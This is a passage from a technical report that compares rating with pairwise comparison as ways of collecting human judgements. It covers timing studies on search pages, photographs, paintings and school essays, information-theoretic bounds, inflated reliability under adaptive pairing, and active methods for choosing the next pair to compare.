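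How far ratings fell behind depends on how one treats ties. Given how often the assessors used each grade, two random pages would get the same grade about a quarter of the time. Carterette and colleagues broke ties with a simulated coin flip, which lowers agreement. If two assessors forced to choose between tied pages would have agreed up to about 70% of the time, direct comparison still had a significant lead, but if they would have agreed more than 80% of the time, ratings were significantly ahead. The assessors' agreement on all pairs was 76%, and tied pages are probably harder than average to choose between, so direct comparison most likely had the advantage.

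### Photographs

For *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (2012), Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk tested observers on ten photographs. Each photograph had six altered versions, three with different levels of compression and three with different amounts of sharpening. Seventeen people rated the images and a separate group of eleven compared them. Everyone repeated each experiment three times on different days.

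In the basic rating method, an observer saw one image for three seconds and chose one of five grades from "excellent" to "bad". In the basic comparison method, an observer saw two versions of a photograph side by side and took as long as necessary to pick the better one. A sorting algorithm chose the pairs, so nobody had to judge every possible pair.

The researchers measured accuracy by effect size, the difference between two versions' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. With a larger effect size, an experimenter needs fewer repetitions to tell the versions apart, where one repetition is one observer judging all the versions once. Comparing gave significantly larger effect sizes than rating. For an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference between neighbouring compression levels, an experimenter would need 38 or 66 repetitions of the rating test, depending on the levels,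 but only 26 or 29 of the comparison test.

Comparing was also faster. With seven versions of each photograph, most observers could get through 52 photographs in half an hour when comparing and 29 when rating. This was partly because the sorting algorithm kept the number of comparisons down. Without it, the time would have risen steeply as the number of versions grew. The fixed three-second display also slowed the raters. Rating seven versions and the original for 29 photographs requires 232 displays, which take nearly 12 of the 30 minutes.

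A third method gave observers a reference by showing them the altered image and its original in turn and having them rate both. This should have improved accuracy if rating is hard because people have nothing to judge against, but Mantiuk and colleagues found no significant difference from rating one image at a time. Observers also got through only 15 photographs in half an hour. A reference may help only if people can see it alongside the item, or having to rate the original too may have cancelled out the benefit.

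### Asking how much better

In both studies some people also had to say how strong their preference was, which should make each comparison more informative. In the fourth method of the photograph study, observers marked the difference in quality on a continuous scale. They managed 32 photographs in half an hour instead of 52, and their answers were no more accurate than simple choices.

The extra option in the search study added less time, with a median of 3.15 seconds against 2.87, but the assessors used it inconsistently. When one assessor called a page definitely better or worse, the other usually agreed on the direction but chose "definitely" only 13% to 25% of the time. People apparently differ in what they mean by a strong preference, much as they differ in what they mean by "Good".

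### The 2026 studies

Three experiments from 2026 had less consistent results. Two are the painting and caption studies by Bethi and colleagues and Minni and colleagues, discussed earlier. In the third, *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026), 36 people watched 58 videos of everyday objects falling. Some objects behaved normally and others behaved in ways their material should not allow. In one block, participants rated how expected each outcome was, and in another they chose the more expected of two outcomes.

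| Material | People analysed | Seconds per rating | Seconds per comparison | More consistent format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 5 | 27.3 | 10.7 | Rating |
| Captions for different pictures | 8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | Comparing |
| Captions for the same picture | 8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | Comparing |
| Videos of falling objects | 36 | not reported | not reported | About equal |

Comparing saved the most time over rating with the paintings, mainly those of recognisable scenes. Participants took 29.2 seconds to rate one of these and 7.5 seconds to compare two, against 25.3 and 13.9 seconds for abstract paintings. The rating times probably cover two answers, since participants scored each painting for both beauty and liking, and Bethi and colleagues list the same time for both scores. The comparison times may cover two answers as well. Practice could also explain some of the speed of the comparisons,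 since participants made them after the ratings.

The comparisons took 74% less time, but they were not very informative, and faster answers are of little use if they are close to random. In the published agreement figures, averaged over every pair of participants, two people made the same choice between recognisable scenes only 44% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers derived choices from the same people's ratings, agreement was 85% for beauty and 69% for liking. The compared paintings may have been near ties, or participants may have been clicking through quickly by then, but five people and five pairs are too few to tell.

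For captions, the differences between individuals were much larger than the average saving. One participant was 4.5 seconds faster at comparing than at rating, and another was 4.1 seconds slower. Minni and colleagues did not find that comparing was significantly faster, though some participants said they had to reread captions to settle on a rating but could choose between captions immediately.

The caption study is also the clearest example of how the choice of pairs affects agreement. Participants agreed on 95% of comparisons between captions for different pictures, 90% of comparisons between captions for the same picture, and 85% of orderings derived from ratings. But the pairs from different pictures were easier, because their captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on the data set's five-point scale, against 1.2 points for captions of the same picture. The orderings derived from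 ratings included every pair that a participant had scored differently, even by one point. Some of the 10-point lead over ratings therefore comes from easier questions, and a fair test would use the same pairs in both formats.

Gaudreau and colleagues expected comparing to do better, because over many trials people may adjust their scale to the videos they have seen and keep using the same few numbers. They used a version of the Elo method to turn the comparisons into scores. These scores correlated strongly with the average ratings, were about as reliable as the ratings when the researchers used only part of the group, and separated normal from surprising videos slightly better. This is the largest of the three studies, and each person used both formats, so its small difference deserves more weight than the large difference found for paintings.

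### What explains the spread

Much of the variation in time comes from how long an item takes to read or look at. Suppose that taking in one item requires $r$ seconds, choosing a rating requires a further $s$, and choosing between two items requires a further $c$. Then

$$T_{\text{rating}} = r + s, \qquad T_{\text{comparison}} = 2r + c$$

and a comparison is quicker only if $s - c > r$, meaning that the easier decision saves more time than the second item takes to read. With a painting that takes 3 seconds to look at, 7 to rate and 2 to compare, a rating takes 10 seconds and a comparison 8. With a text that takes a minute to read and the same decision times, a rating takes 67 seconds and a comparison 122.

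The formula also explains why the search assessors had such an advantage. They had already read one of the two pages, so their comparisons took closer to $r + c$, which is less than $r + s$ whenever choosing is easier than rating. Dividing the time by the number of items also makes comparing look faster. In the long-text example, comparing takes 61 seconds per item and rating takes 67, even though comparing takes far longer per answer.

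None of these experiments used chatbot replies, which often take longer to read than a caption or a search page takes to judge. The closest material was the paragraphs with spelling mistakes, which took workers about 66 seconds each to rate. Comparing cut the time by 40%, though on the simple account above it should have saved little, because workers still had to read everything. Workers may have stopped counting mistakes as soon as one paragraph looked worse, and their error rate of 40%, not far from guessing, suggests that they weren't reading carefully. Annotators who compare long replies could take the same shortcut, and comparing would then save time because they read less carefully. A study of chatbot replies would need to time both formats and check whether annotators noticed planted errors.

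Familiarity with the scale seems to affect accuracy more than time. Comparing clearly reduced errors in two tasks, and both used scales that few people practise, the percentage of a box that a circle fills and the frequency of a piano note. The two formats had much closer error rates for ages, which most people have some experience of judging, and for distances between American cities, which American workers have some idea of. Practice evidently doesn't make rating as quick as comparing, though. Ages showed the largest saving in time of all seven tasks, and search assessors who were used to grading pages still took about twice as long to grade them as to compare them.

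Small samples account for some of the remaining spread. Thousands of judgements from six people give precise estimates for those six, but not for annotators in general. All six were faster at comparing, which is some evidence of a wider pattern. If each person were equally likely to be faster or slower, all six would fall on the same side only about once in 32 times. In the caption study, five people were faster at comparing and three were slower, which is close to an even split.

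## The total effort of scoring a whole set of items

A project can take longer with faster answers if it needs many more of them. Each comparison conveys at most one bit. Fifty items can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, so identifying one order takes about 214 bits. Even an annotator who never made a mistake would need at least 215 comparisons to be sure of the right order, while rating each item once takes only 50 ratings. Those ratings wouldn't determine the full order, though, because a five-point rating conveys at most 2.3 bits and 50 of them leave many ties.

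A set of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items. But a perfect annotator could order those 1,000 items with fewer than 9,000 comparisons, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody has to compare A with C. Real annotators make mistakes, so a project also needs repeated answers, and the number depends on how much information each answer provides.

### The information in one answer

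Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about an unknown number. Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total, so four times the information halves the typical error.

Suppose two items have utilities that differ by $\Delta$. As in the Thurstone model, the annotator forms an impression of each item, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the annotator rates both items and reports these impressions without rounding, the difference between the ratings is $\Delta$ plus noise with variance $2\sigma^2$. The two ratings together therefore give $1/(2\sigma^2)$, or $0.5/\sigma^2$, of information about $\Delta$.

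An annotator who compares the items has the same two impressions but reports only which is stronger. If $p$ is the chance of choosing A, one answer carries

$$I = \frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap would noticeably change people's choices, and the denominator is the variance of a single choice. In the Thurstone model $p = \Phi(z)$, with $z = \Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$, which gives

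$$I = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{2\sigma^2\,\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. At an exact tie, $\varphi$ is 0.399 and $\Phi$ is 0.5, so the comparison carries $0.32/\sigma^2$. That is 64% of what the two ratings carry (exactly $2/\pi$).

The share falls as the gap widens, from 53% when the utilities differ by $\sigma$ to 30% at $2\sigma$ and 11% at $3\sigma$. At $3\sigma$ the annotator picks the better item 98% of the time and would pick it about as often at $4\sigma$, so the researcher learns little about the size of the gap from the choice, while ratings still measure it. When two items are nearly tied, each answer is almost random, but the researcher can infer from a run of evenly split answers that the gap is small.

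Ratings have a further advantage in a large set, because a rating of A helps to measure the gap between A and every other item. A comparison of A with B locates A only relative to B, whose own utility is uncertain. Suppose annotators give $m$ answers, spread evenly. With ratings, each item gets $m/n$ of them, and the variance of any gap is $2n\sigma^2/m$. With comparisons, each pair gets $2m/[n(n-1)]$ direct answers. There are also $n-2$ indirect routes through a third item, each worth half as much as the direct one, and together they multiply the information by $n/2$. If every pair is a near tie, the variance is

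$$\frac{\pi(n-1)\sigma^2}{m}$$

For a large set, the variance with comparisons is 1.57 times the variance with ratings. Annotators therefore need about 157 comparisons to match 100 ratings, even though they look at two items in each comparison.

Extra speed or lower noise can reverse this. If $t$ is the time per answer and $\sigma$ the noise in one impression under each format, comparing is more efficient when

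$$t_{\text{comparison}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{comparison}} < 0.64\; t_{\text{rating}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rating}}$$

If comparisons and ratings are equally noisy, comparing saves time overall only when a comparison takes less than 64% as long as a rating. The search assessors took 2.87 seconds per comparison and 6.33 per rating, a ratio of 45%, which is well below that threshold. The caption judges took 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, a ratio of 93%, so comparing would save them time only if it was also less noisy. If the two take equally long, the noise in comparisons must be below 80% of the noise in ratings. These thresholds favour comparing because they assume near ties, and with gaps of around $2\sigma$ the 64% would fall to about 30%. They also leave out the way real raters round their answers and use the scale differently from one another, which favours rating.

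### A theorem and a test with five workers

Shah and colleagues proved how the error grows with the size of a project. They considered the average squared error per item, using the best possible estimation method on the least favourable set of utilities. If the answers are numerous and spread evenly, the error with ratings is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{m}$$

and the error with comparisons lies between two limits:

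$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{n s^2}{m} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{n s^2}{m}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in a rating and $s$ is the noise in a comparison, which combines two impressions. The factor $\kappa$ is $\Phi(2B/s)\,[1-\Phi(2B/s)]$, where $B$ is the furthest any utility may lie from the average. $\kappa$ gets smaller as the best and worst items move further apart.

Both errors are proportional to $n/m$. Doubling the number of items therefore requires twice as many answers to keep the same error in either format, even though the number of pairs roughly quadruples. If comparing is more efficient for 20 items, it will also be more efficient for 2,000, as long as the noise and the range of utilities stay the same.

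The theorem doesn't determine which format that is, because its limits are far apart. If $B$ equals $s$, the multiplier on $ns^2/m$ could be anything from 0.00002 to 10,000. Shah and colleagues instead suggest a pilot in which annotators answer a few questions with known answers in both formats, so the researcher can estimate the noise in each.

They also tested whether comparisons produce better estimates in practice, using three of their Mechanical Turk tasks. They drew five workers at random from each format, estimated every item's value from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

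| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparing gave a more accurate order than rating in all three tasks. It also roughly halved the squared error for distances. For spelling, rating had a very slightly lower error, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between samples of five workers. The estimates were poor in both formats, since a squared error of 0.35 means a typical error of about 0.6 on a scale 2 units wide.

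Comparing's clearest advantage over rating, which was for distances, may come from figures that the researchers have since corrected. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the error rate that the researchers first reported for rating distances. They later revised that rate to 20%, which would correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.6, slightly better than comparing achieved.

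### Which pairs to compare

The same number of comparisons can give very different accuracy depending on how they connect the items. Researchers represent the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that somebody has compared.

Suppose a school wants to rank 50 essays from two classes of 25. Each teacher compares every pair within one class, and a single pair links the two classes. That makes 601 pairs and, with two answers on each, 1,202 comparisons. If all the pairs are near ties, the standard error of a gap between two essays in the same class is about $0.35\sigma$. But only two answers compare one class with the other, so the standard error of a gap between essays in different classes is at least $1.25\sigma$. If the teachers had spread the same 1,202 comparisons over all 50 essays, every gap would have had a standard error of about $0.36\sigma$.

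The penalty for a poorly connected set of comparisons grows with the number of items. Shah and colleagues showed that the total squared error is at most proportional to $n^2s^2/m$ when every pair is compared equally often, but their upper bound for two clusters joined by one link is proportional to $n^3s^2/m$. In their 2015 paper, they relate the error to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of the graph of compared pairs, which is close to zero when removing a few links would split the graph in two.

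Annotators can compare each item with only a few others, as long as those others are scattered across the set. Shah and colleagues found that a graph of comparisons like this, called an expander, has the same rate of error as the complete graph, which includes every pair, and needs far fewer different pairs. The painting study by Zhao and colleagues used half of all possible pairs. When the specialists had not compared two paintings directly, they had compared both with at least one third painting.

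### Seven hours of rating and 108 of comparing

That study also shows how the number of answers can add more to the total effort than the time each one takes. Each time the specialists viewed one painting or a pair, they gave five answers, on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

The specialists viewed single paintings 750 times to rate them, for an average of 34 seconds, and pairs 9,180 times to compare them, for an average of 42 seconds. Rating took 7 hours in total and comparing took 108, almost entirely because comparing involved 12 times as many viewings.

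The extra time spent comparing did produce more consistent rankings, but adding raters would have achieved this in less time. For each format, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the ranking from part of the panel matched the ranking from all five specialists. One specialist's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's, and one specialist's ratings had a correlation of 0.791. With ratings from three specialists, the correlation rose to 0.910. On average, a specialist spent 7.2 hours comparing but only 28 minutes rating, so three specialists' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total. The 0.910 is somewhat inflated because those three specialists made up most of the panel they were compared with.

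The study's design may also have affected the times. Everyone rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they began comparing. While rating, they could consult a side panel of reference paintings, which may have slowed them but should have made their ratings more consistent.

### Comparing instead of marking in schools

School examiners have the longest practical experience of this trade-off. In the method they call comparative judgement, several examiners see pairs of pupils' answers, known as scripts, and pick the better one in each pair. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the choices into a score for each script. In ordinary marking, one examiner marks each script using a detailed mark scheme.

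The usual measure of quality for comparative judgement is scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - E^2}{S^2}$$

Here $S$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and $E$ is their typical standard error. Under the model, a value of 0.87 means that 87% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between scripts and the rest is error.

In McMahon and Jones (2015), *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment*, five teachers at an Irish secondary school judged 154 pupils' reports on a chemistry experiment. They made 1,550 comparisons averaging 33 seconds each, which took about 14 hours. Two of them also marked the reports in about three hours, and marking every report twice would have taken about six. The reliability of the comparisons was 0.87. The two methods did not measure quite the same thing. Teachers who compared reports paid most attention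 to an open question that asked pupils to explain the experiment, while marking gave more credit for recalling facts.

Longer scripts take much more time per comparison. *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin), a study by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had teams of 12 to 15 examiners compare answers to three history questions. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) analysed comparisons and marks for 150 English essays of about 500 words. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) timed 15 examiners on English essays from a national exam for 16-year-olds.

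| Study | Minutes per comparison | Comparisons per script | Minutes per script, comparing | Minutes per script, one mark | Reliability of comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon and Jones | 0.55 | 20 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Benton and Gallacher | 3.5 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 7 (estimated) | 0.72 |
| Holmes and colleagues | 5 | 23 to 27 | 57 to 68 | 15 (assumed) | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Walland and Benton | 3.65 | 18.7 | 34 | 8.9 | 0.87 |

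In all four studies, comparing took three to five times as long per script as marking once. *Comparative Judgement*, from AQA, one of England's exam boards, says the method still takes too much time and too many resources to be a viable alternative to exam marking.

These totals don't show which method is more efficient, because the comparisons may also have produced better scores than a single mark. Reliability figures don't show whether they did, because researchers calculate reliability differently for marks and for comparisons. Three of the studies therefore also checked how well each method's scores predicted the same pupils' results in another test.

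Holmes and colleagues got the most favourable result for comparing. For one question, they repeatedly refitted the model to random subsets of the 705 comparisons. With 4.2 comparisons per script, the scores predicted pupils' results on another paper about as well as one examiner's marks did (a correlation of 0.48). With 5.0, they did as well as the average of two examiners' marks (0.55). At two and a half minutes per script for each comparison, comparing takes 10.5 minutes per script to match one examiner and 12.5 to match two, while marking takes perhaps 15 and 30 minutes respectively.

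But the researchers did not time the marking. They assumed it took about as long as a separate task in which each examiner ranked all 60 scripts, which the examiners estimated took 14.6 hours on average. They also warn that with so few comparisons the model is close to failing. Such a large improvement from less than one extra comparison per script probably reflects that instability, so an exam board would need a safety margin, which would reduce the saving.

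### Does comparing help, or only reading each script more often?

Scores from comparisons also draw on many more judgements than a single mark does, so their quality may have little to do with seeing two scripts together. To test this, Benton and Gallacher used marks from an earlier study in which 17 examiners had each marked the same 150 essays. For each real comparison on record, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the two essays. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner and decided ties by coin flip. They then fitted the same model to these artificial comparisons as to the real ones.

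The table shows how well each set of scores predicted pupils' coursework marks in English language and their overall results in English literature. "Adjusted" marks allow for differences in how harshly examiners mark and how much of the scale they use.

| Scores from | Minutes per essay | Correlation with language coursework | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
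| One mark, adjusted | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the results about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays side by side gave no visible advantage. Adjusting single marks for markers' harshness closed between a third and a half of their gap with real comparisons. Two adjusted marks did at least as well as 13.4 comparisons per essay and took 60% of the time. With about 125 pupils, each correlation has a standard error of around 0.06, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from comparing.

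The last two rows also show how much information a choice discards. The artificial comparisons used 13.4 marks per essay but kept only which of two marks was higher, and they predicted pupils' results no better than two adjusted marks did. This is roughly consistent with the calculation for large sets, which implies that about 1,000 comparisons among the 150 essays would be equivalent to at most 640 ratings, or about four per essay. The equivalent would be lower if many of the pairs were far apart in quality.

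For long essays and trained examiners, the main benefit of comparative judgement seems to come from collecting many judgements and correcting for differences between examiners. This doesn't hold for all material. Workers who compared circles made far fewer errors than those who estimated each circle's area. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues converted each specialist's ratings into choices on the same pairs the specialist had compared directly. All five specialists agreed on 42% of the pairs when comparing and 29% when the choices came from ratings. A person can see two circles or two paintings at once, but has to read two essays one after the other.

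Comparing is still faster in practice. Examiners would have had to spend 94 minutes marking each essay to produce the artificial comparisons, four times as long as the real comparisons took. Benton and Gallacher asked whether a simpler mark scheme could make marking as quick as comparing, and Walland and Benton later tried one. Examiners picked one of a few levels for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, rather than an exact mark. This took 3.13 minutes per essay, compared with 8.92 for ordinary marking and 3.65 for comparing a pair.

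| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with another essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only, one examiner | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only, two examiners | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Comparing, 4 per essay | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary marking, one examiner | 149 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparing, 10 per essay | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
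| Comparing, 18.7 per essay | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three quick ratings predicted pupils' marks on another essay as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. The study doesn't prove that the ratings were better, because the examiners judged a different set of 150 essays with each method and the differences in correlation were not statistically significant. The evidence that ratings take less time is stronger. Much of the time that comparing saves over ordinary marking comes from not using a detailed mark scheme, and examiners can also rate essays without one.

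Walland and Benton also had examiners rank essays in packs of ten, which took about half an hour per pack. With each essay in three packs, 1,000 essays would take 153 hours. The reliability was 0.80, but the correlation with another essay was only 0.58, although ordinary marks also predicted slightly less well for that set of essays.

### Reliability figures that are too high

Comparing items takes many answers, but choosing the pairs more carefully could reduce the number needed. In adaptive comparative judgement, an algorithm uses the results so far to pair scripts that seem close in quality. An early paper, *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), reported a reliability of 0.97 after 23 judges had compared 564 geography essays. However, according to Holmes and colleagues, the scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with ordinary marks.

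Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the answers are random. Suppose 64 essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. After three rounds, about eight essays will have won every time, however the algorithm pairs them. Under random pairing, those eight will have beaten opponents with average records, but under adaptive pairing they will have beaten essays that had also won until then, so the model rates them as outstanding. The algorithm also rarely pairs them with low-ranked essays, so there are few comparisons that could show they are no better.

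Lucky wins therefore spread the estimated scores further apart, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between items. If the estimated scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical error of 0.8, the reliability is 0.84. If luck doubles the standard deviation to 4 and the error stays the same, the formula gives 0.96.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports the same problem with real examiners, using the 150 essays that Benton and Gallacher later analysed. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72. Examiners then compared every pair within a subset of the essays, which showed how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for this lowered the 0.97 to 0.84 in the published analysis (0.82 in the conference version).

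Even the corrected figure did not correspond to better predictions. In Benton and Gallacher's analysis, scores from adaptive pairs correlated with pupils' other results at 0.512 and 0.578, compared with 0.572 and 0.611 for random pairs. This was despite examiners making slightly more adaptive comparisons per essay. The sample is too small to show that adaptive pairing did harm, but a real rise in reliability from 0.72 to 0.97 should have visibly improved the correlations.

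Because of these findings, the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024).

Kinnear, Jones and Davies note in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that the other common measure, besides scale separation, is split-halves reliability. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, fit a model to each group's answers and see how well the two sets of scores agree. This doesn't solve the problem if both groups took part in the same adaptive session, because one group's answers helped decide which pairs the other group saw. A safer test of an adaptive method is how well its scores predict new comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, or a result the algorithm didn't influence.

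## How an algorithm chooses the next pair

The possible saving from choosing pairs well is easiest to see with an annotator who never makes mistakes. No choice of pair can guarantee that the answer will rule out more than half of the possible orders. By the calculation that gave 215 comparisons for 50 items, an algorithm therefore needs at least 525 to be sure of ordering 100 items. Comparing every pair would take 4,950.

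Ordinary sorting comes close to this minimum. Suppose 63 items are already ranked and the algorithm has to place one more. The annotator first compares the new item with the 32nd. If the new item is better, it must also be better than everything below the 32nd, so the next comparison is with the 16th. Six comparisons are enough to place the new item, which settles all 63 pairs that contain it. Sorting 100 items this way takes at most 573 comparisons.

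### When the items have known features

The figure of 525 applies when any order is possible, but an algorithm with some information about the items can rule out most orders in advance. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) calculate how many comparisons this saves. They assume that every item has a known position in a space with $d$ dimensions, that the annotator has an ideal point in the same space, and that the annotator always prefers the item closer to that point.

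Suppose 100 films differ only in length, and a viewer prefers films closer to their ideal length. If they prefer a 90-minute film to a 150-minute one, their ideal must be below 120 minutes, the midpoint of the two. They must then also prefer the shorter film in every pair whose midpoint is above 120 minutes, so the algorithm only needs to ask about pairs with midpoints below 120 minutes. The 4,950 pairs have at most 4,950 different midpoints, so there are at most 4,951 possible orders, and 13 answers are enough to find the right one.

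With two features, a line replaces the midpoint, and each answer shows which side of the line the ideal point is on. About 12 million orders are then possible for 100 items, so the minimum is 24 answers. With $n$ items and $d$ features, the number of possible orders grows like $n^{2d}$ and the minimum number of answers like $2d\log_2 n$.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. It asks about a pair only if the line dividing the two items crosses the region where the ideal point could still be. Once $k$ items are in order, this region is so small that the chance of having to compare the next item with any particular one of them is at most proportional to $d/k^2$. There are $k$ such pairs, so the next item needs, on average, at most a constant times $d/k$ answers. Summed over all $n$ items, the average total is at most a constant times $d \log n$. In simulations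 with 100 items and no errors, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of answers.

Random selection does very badly by this standard. The exact order is certain only if the annotator has answered every query whose line borders the final region. With two features there are at least two such lines, so a random half of the pairs has at most a 25% chance of including them all. For a 50% chance, the annotator would have to judge about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. But few projects need the exact order, and a much smaller random sample is enough to get most of it right.

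The bound also describes an average over all possible orders. Even with two features, some arrangements of the items need at least $n-1$ answers. A bigger concern is whether the features capture everything the annotator cares about. Jamieson and Nowak tested this with stored human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were to each other. They treated each signal in turn as the ideal point and had the algorithm order the others by similarity to it. Someone who misjudges a pair may well make the same mistake again, so the algorithm checked doubtful queries through third items instead of repeating them, counting "A over C" and "C over B" as a vote for A over B.

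On a two-dimensional map of the signals, the algorithm used an average of 14.5% of the pairs, or about 720 comparisons. A perfect annotator would need fewer to sort the items without any features. The resulting order still disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. Most of this error came from the map, which disagreed with the human judgements on 23% of pairs. The researchers had built the map from the full set of similarity judgements, so the test doesn't show how many comparisons the method would save someone who had none of those judgements.

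### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

One answer rarely shows for certain which item a real annotator prefers, so the algorithm has to work with probabilities. A model may predict 50% because it has not yet learned the annotator's taste (epistemic uncertainty) or because the annotator has no firm preference (aleatoric uncertainty). More answers can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty.

Suppose an annotator favours either short or detailed chatbot replies, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Pair A consists of two similar replies of the same length, so either kind of annotator has a 50% chance of choosing the first. Pair B consists of a short reply and a detailed one. The chance of choosing the short reply is 90% if the annotator favours short replies and 10% if they favour detailed ones, which also averages 50%. The choice is equally uncertain for both pairs, but only the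 choice in pair B gives evidence about which kind of annotator this is.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling selects the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It takes little compute because it needs only one model and one prediction per pair. But it gives pairs A and B the same score, and an algorithm that keeps choosing pairs like A will collect essentially random answers.

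The rule works well if annotators make mistakes equally often on every pair. If the error rate is always 10%, each hypothesis predicts either 90% or 10%, so the average prediction can be 50% only when the hypotheses disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, answers are noisier for near ties, so the average can also be 50% when the hypotheses agree that the two items are nearly tied.

### Disagreement among several models

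Another approach, query by committee, trains several models, for example on different random subsets of the answers, and selects the pair on which their predictions differ most. The two hypotheses make identical predictions for pair A, so the algorithm does not select it.

The simplest version counts how many models predict that each option will be preferred. This ignores how far each probability is from 50%, so predictions of 51% and 49% count as the same disagreement as 90% and 10%. A better version measures how far each model's prediction is from the average prediction.

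Models that share a blind spot can agree and all be wrong. For example, if every model uses features that leave out tone, none of them will reveal that the annotator cares about it. Retraining several models after every answer also takes more computing. One way to avoid the retraining is to use models of earlier annotators as the committee, which helps most when the new annotator has given few answers. Because that committee never changes, the algorithm also has to skip pairs on which the new annotator's preference is already clear.

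### Information gain

Information gain turns disagreement into bits. The uncertainty of a yes/no answer with probability $p$ is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%. The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the algorithm knew which hypothesis was true. For pair A, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For pair B, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the annotator chooses the short reply in pair B, the probability that they favour short replies rises from 50% to 90%. For a pair with predictions of 51% and 49%, the gain is 0.0003 bits.

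Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, no sequence of queries is better than always choosing the most informative next one. Without those conditions, a better sequence could in principle exist. In their model, the error rate is the same for every query, and the algorithm can invent options with whatever features it needs. If annotators choose the wrong option 10% of the time, no comparison can yield more than 0.53 bits of information. The algorithm can reach this limit every time by inventing a pair for which the two possible true answers are equally likely, so no other plan can yield more in total.

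The same limit raises the sorting bound. Ordering 100 items with a 10% error rate takes at least about 990 answers on average, compared with 525 when the annotator makes no mistakes.

A fixed set of real items may not contain a pair that splits the possibilities exactly in half. Pallone and colleagues showed that the information lost is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from an even split, so a slightly uneven split loses little. With a 10% error rate, a 60/40 split yields 0.51 bits and an 80/20 split yields 0.36.

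Choosing pairs by information gain works well only if the hypotheses are roughly right. If the annotator chooses by tone and the model includes only length, the algorithm will use its queries to learn about length. The rule also gives equal weight to all information about the model, whether or not it matters for the task.

### D-optimal design

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. Suppose each item's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Let $\theta$ be the list of weights and $z$ the list of feature differences between two items, so that $\theta^\top z$ is the difference in their utilities. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability $p$ of choosing the first item. Because there are several unknown weights, the Fisher information is a matrix:

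$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

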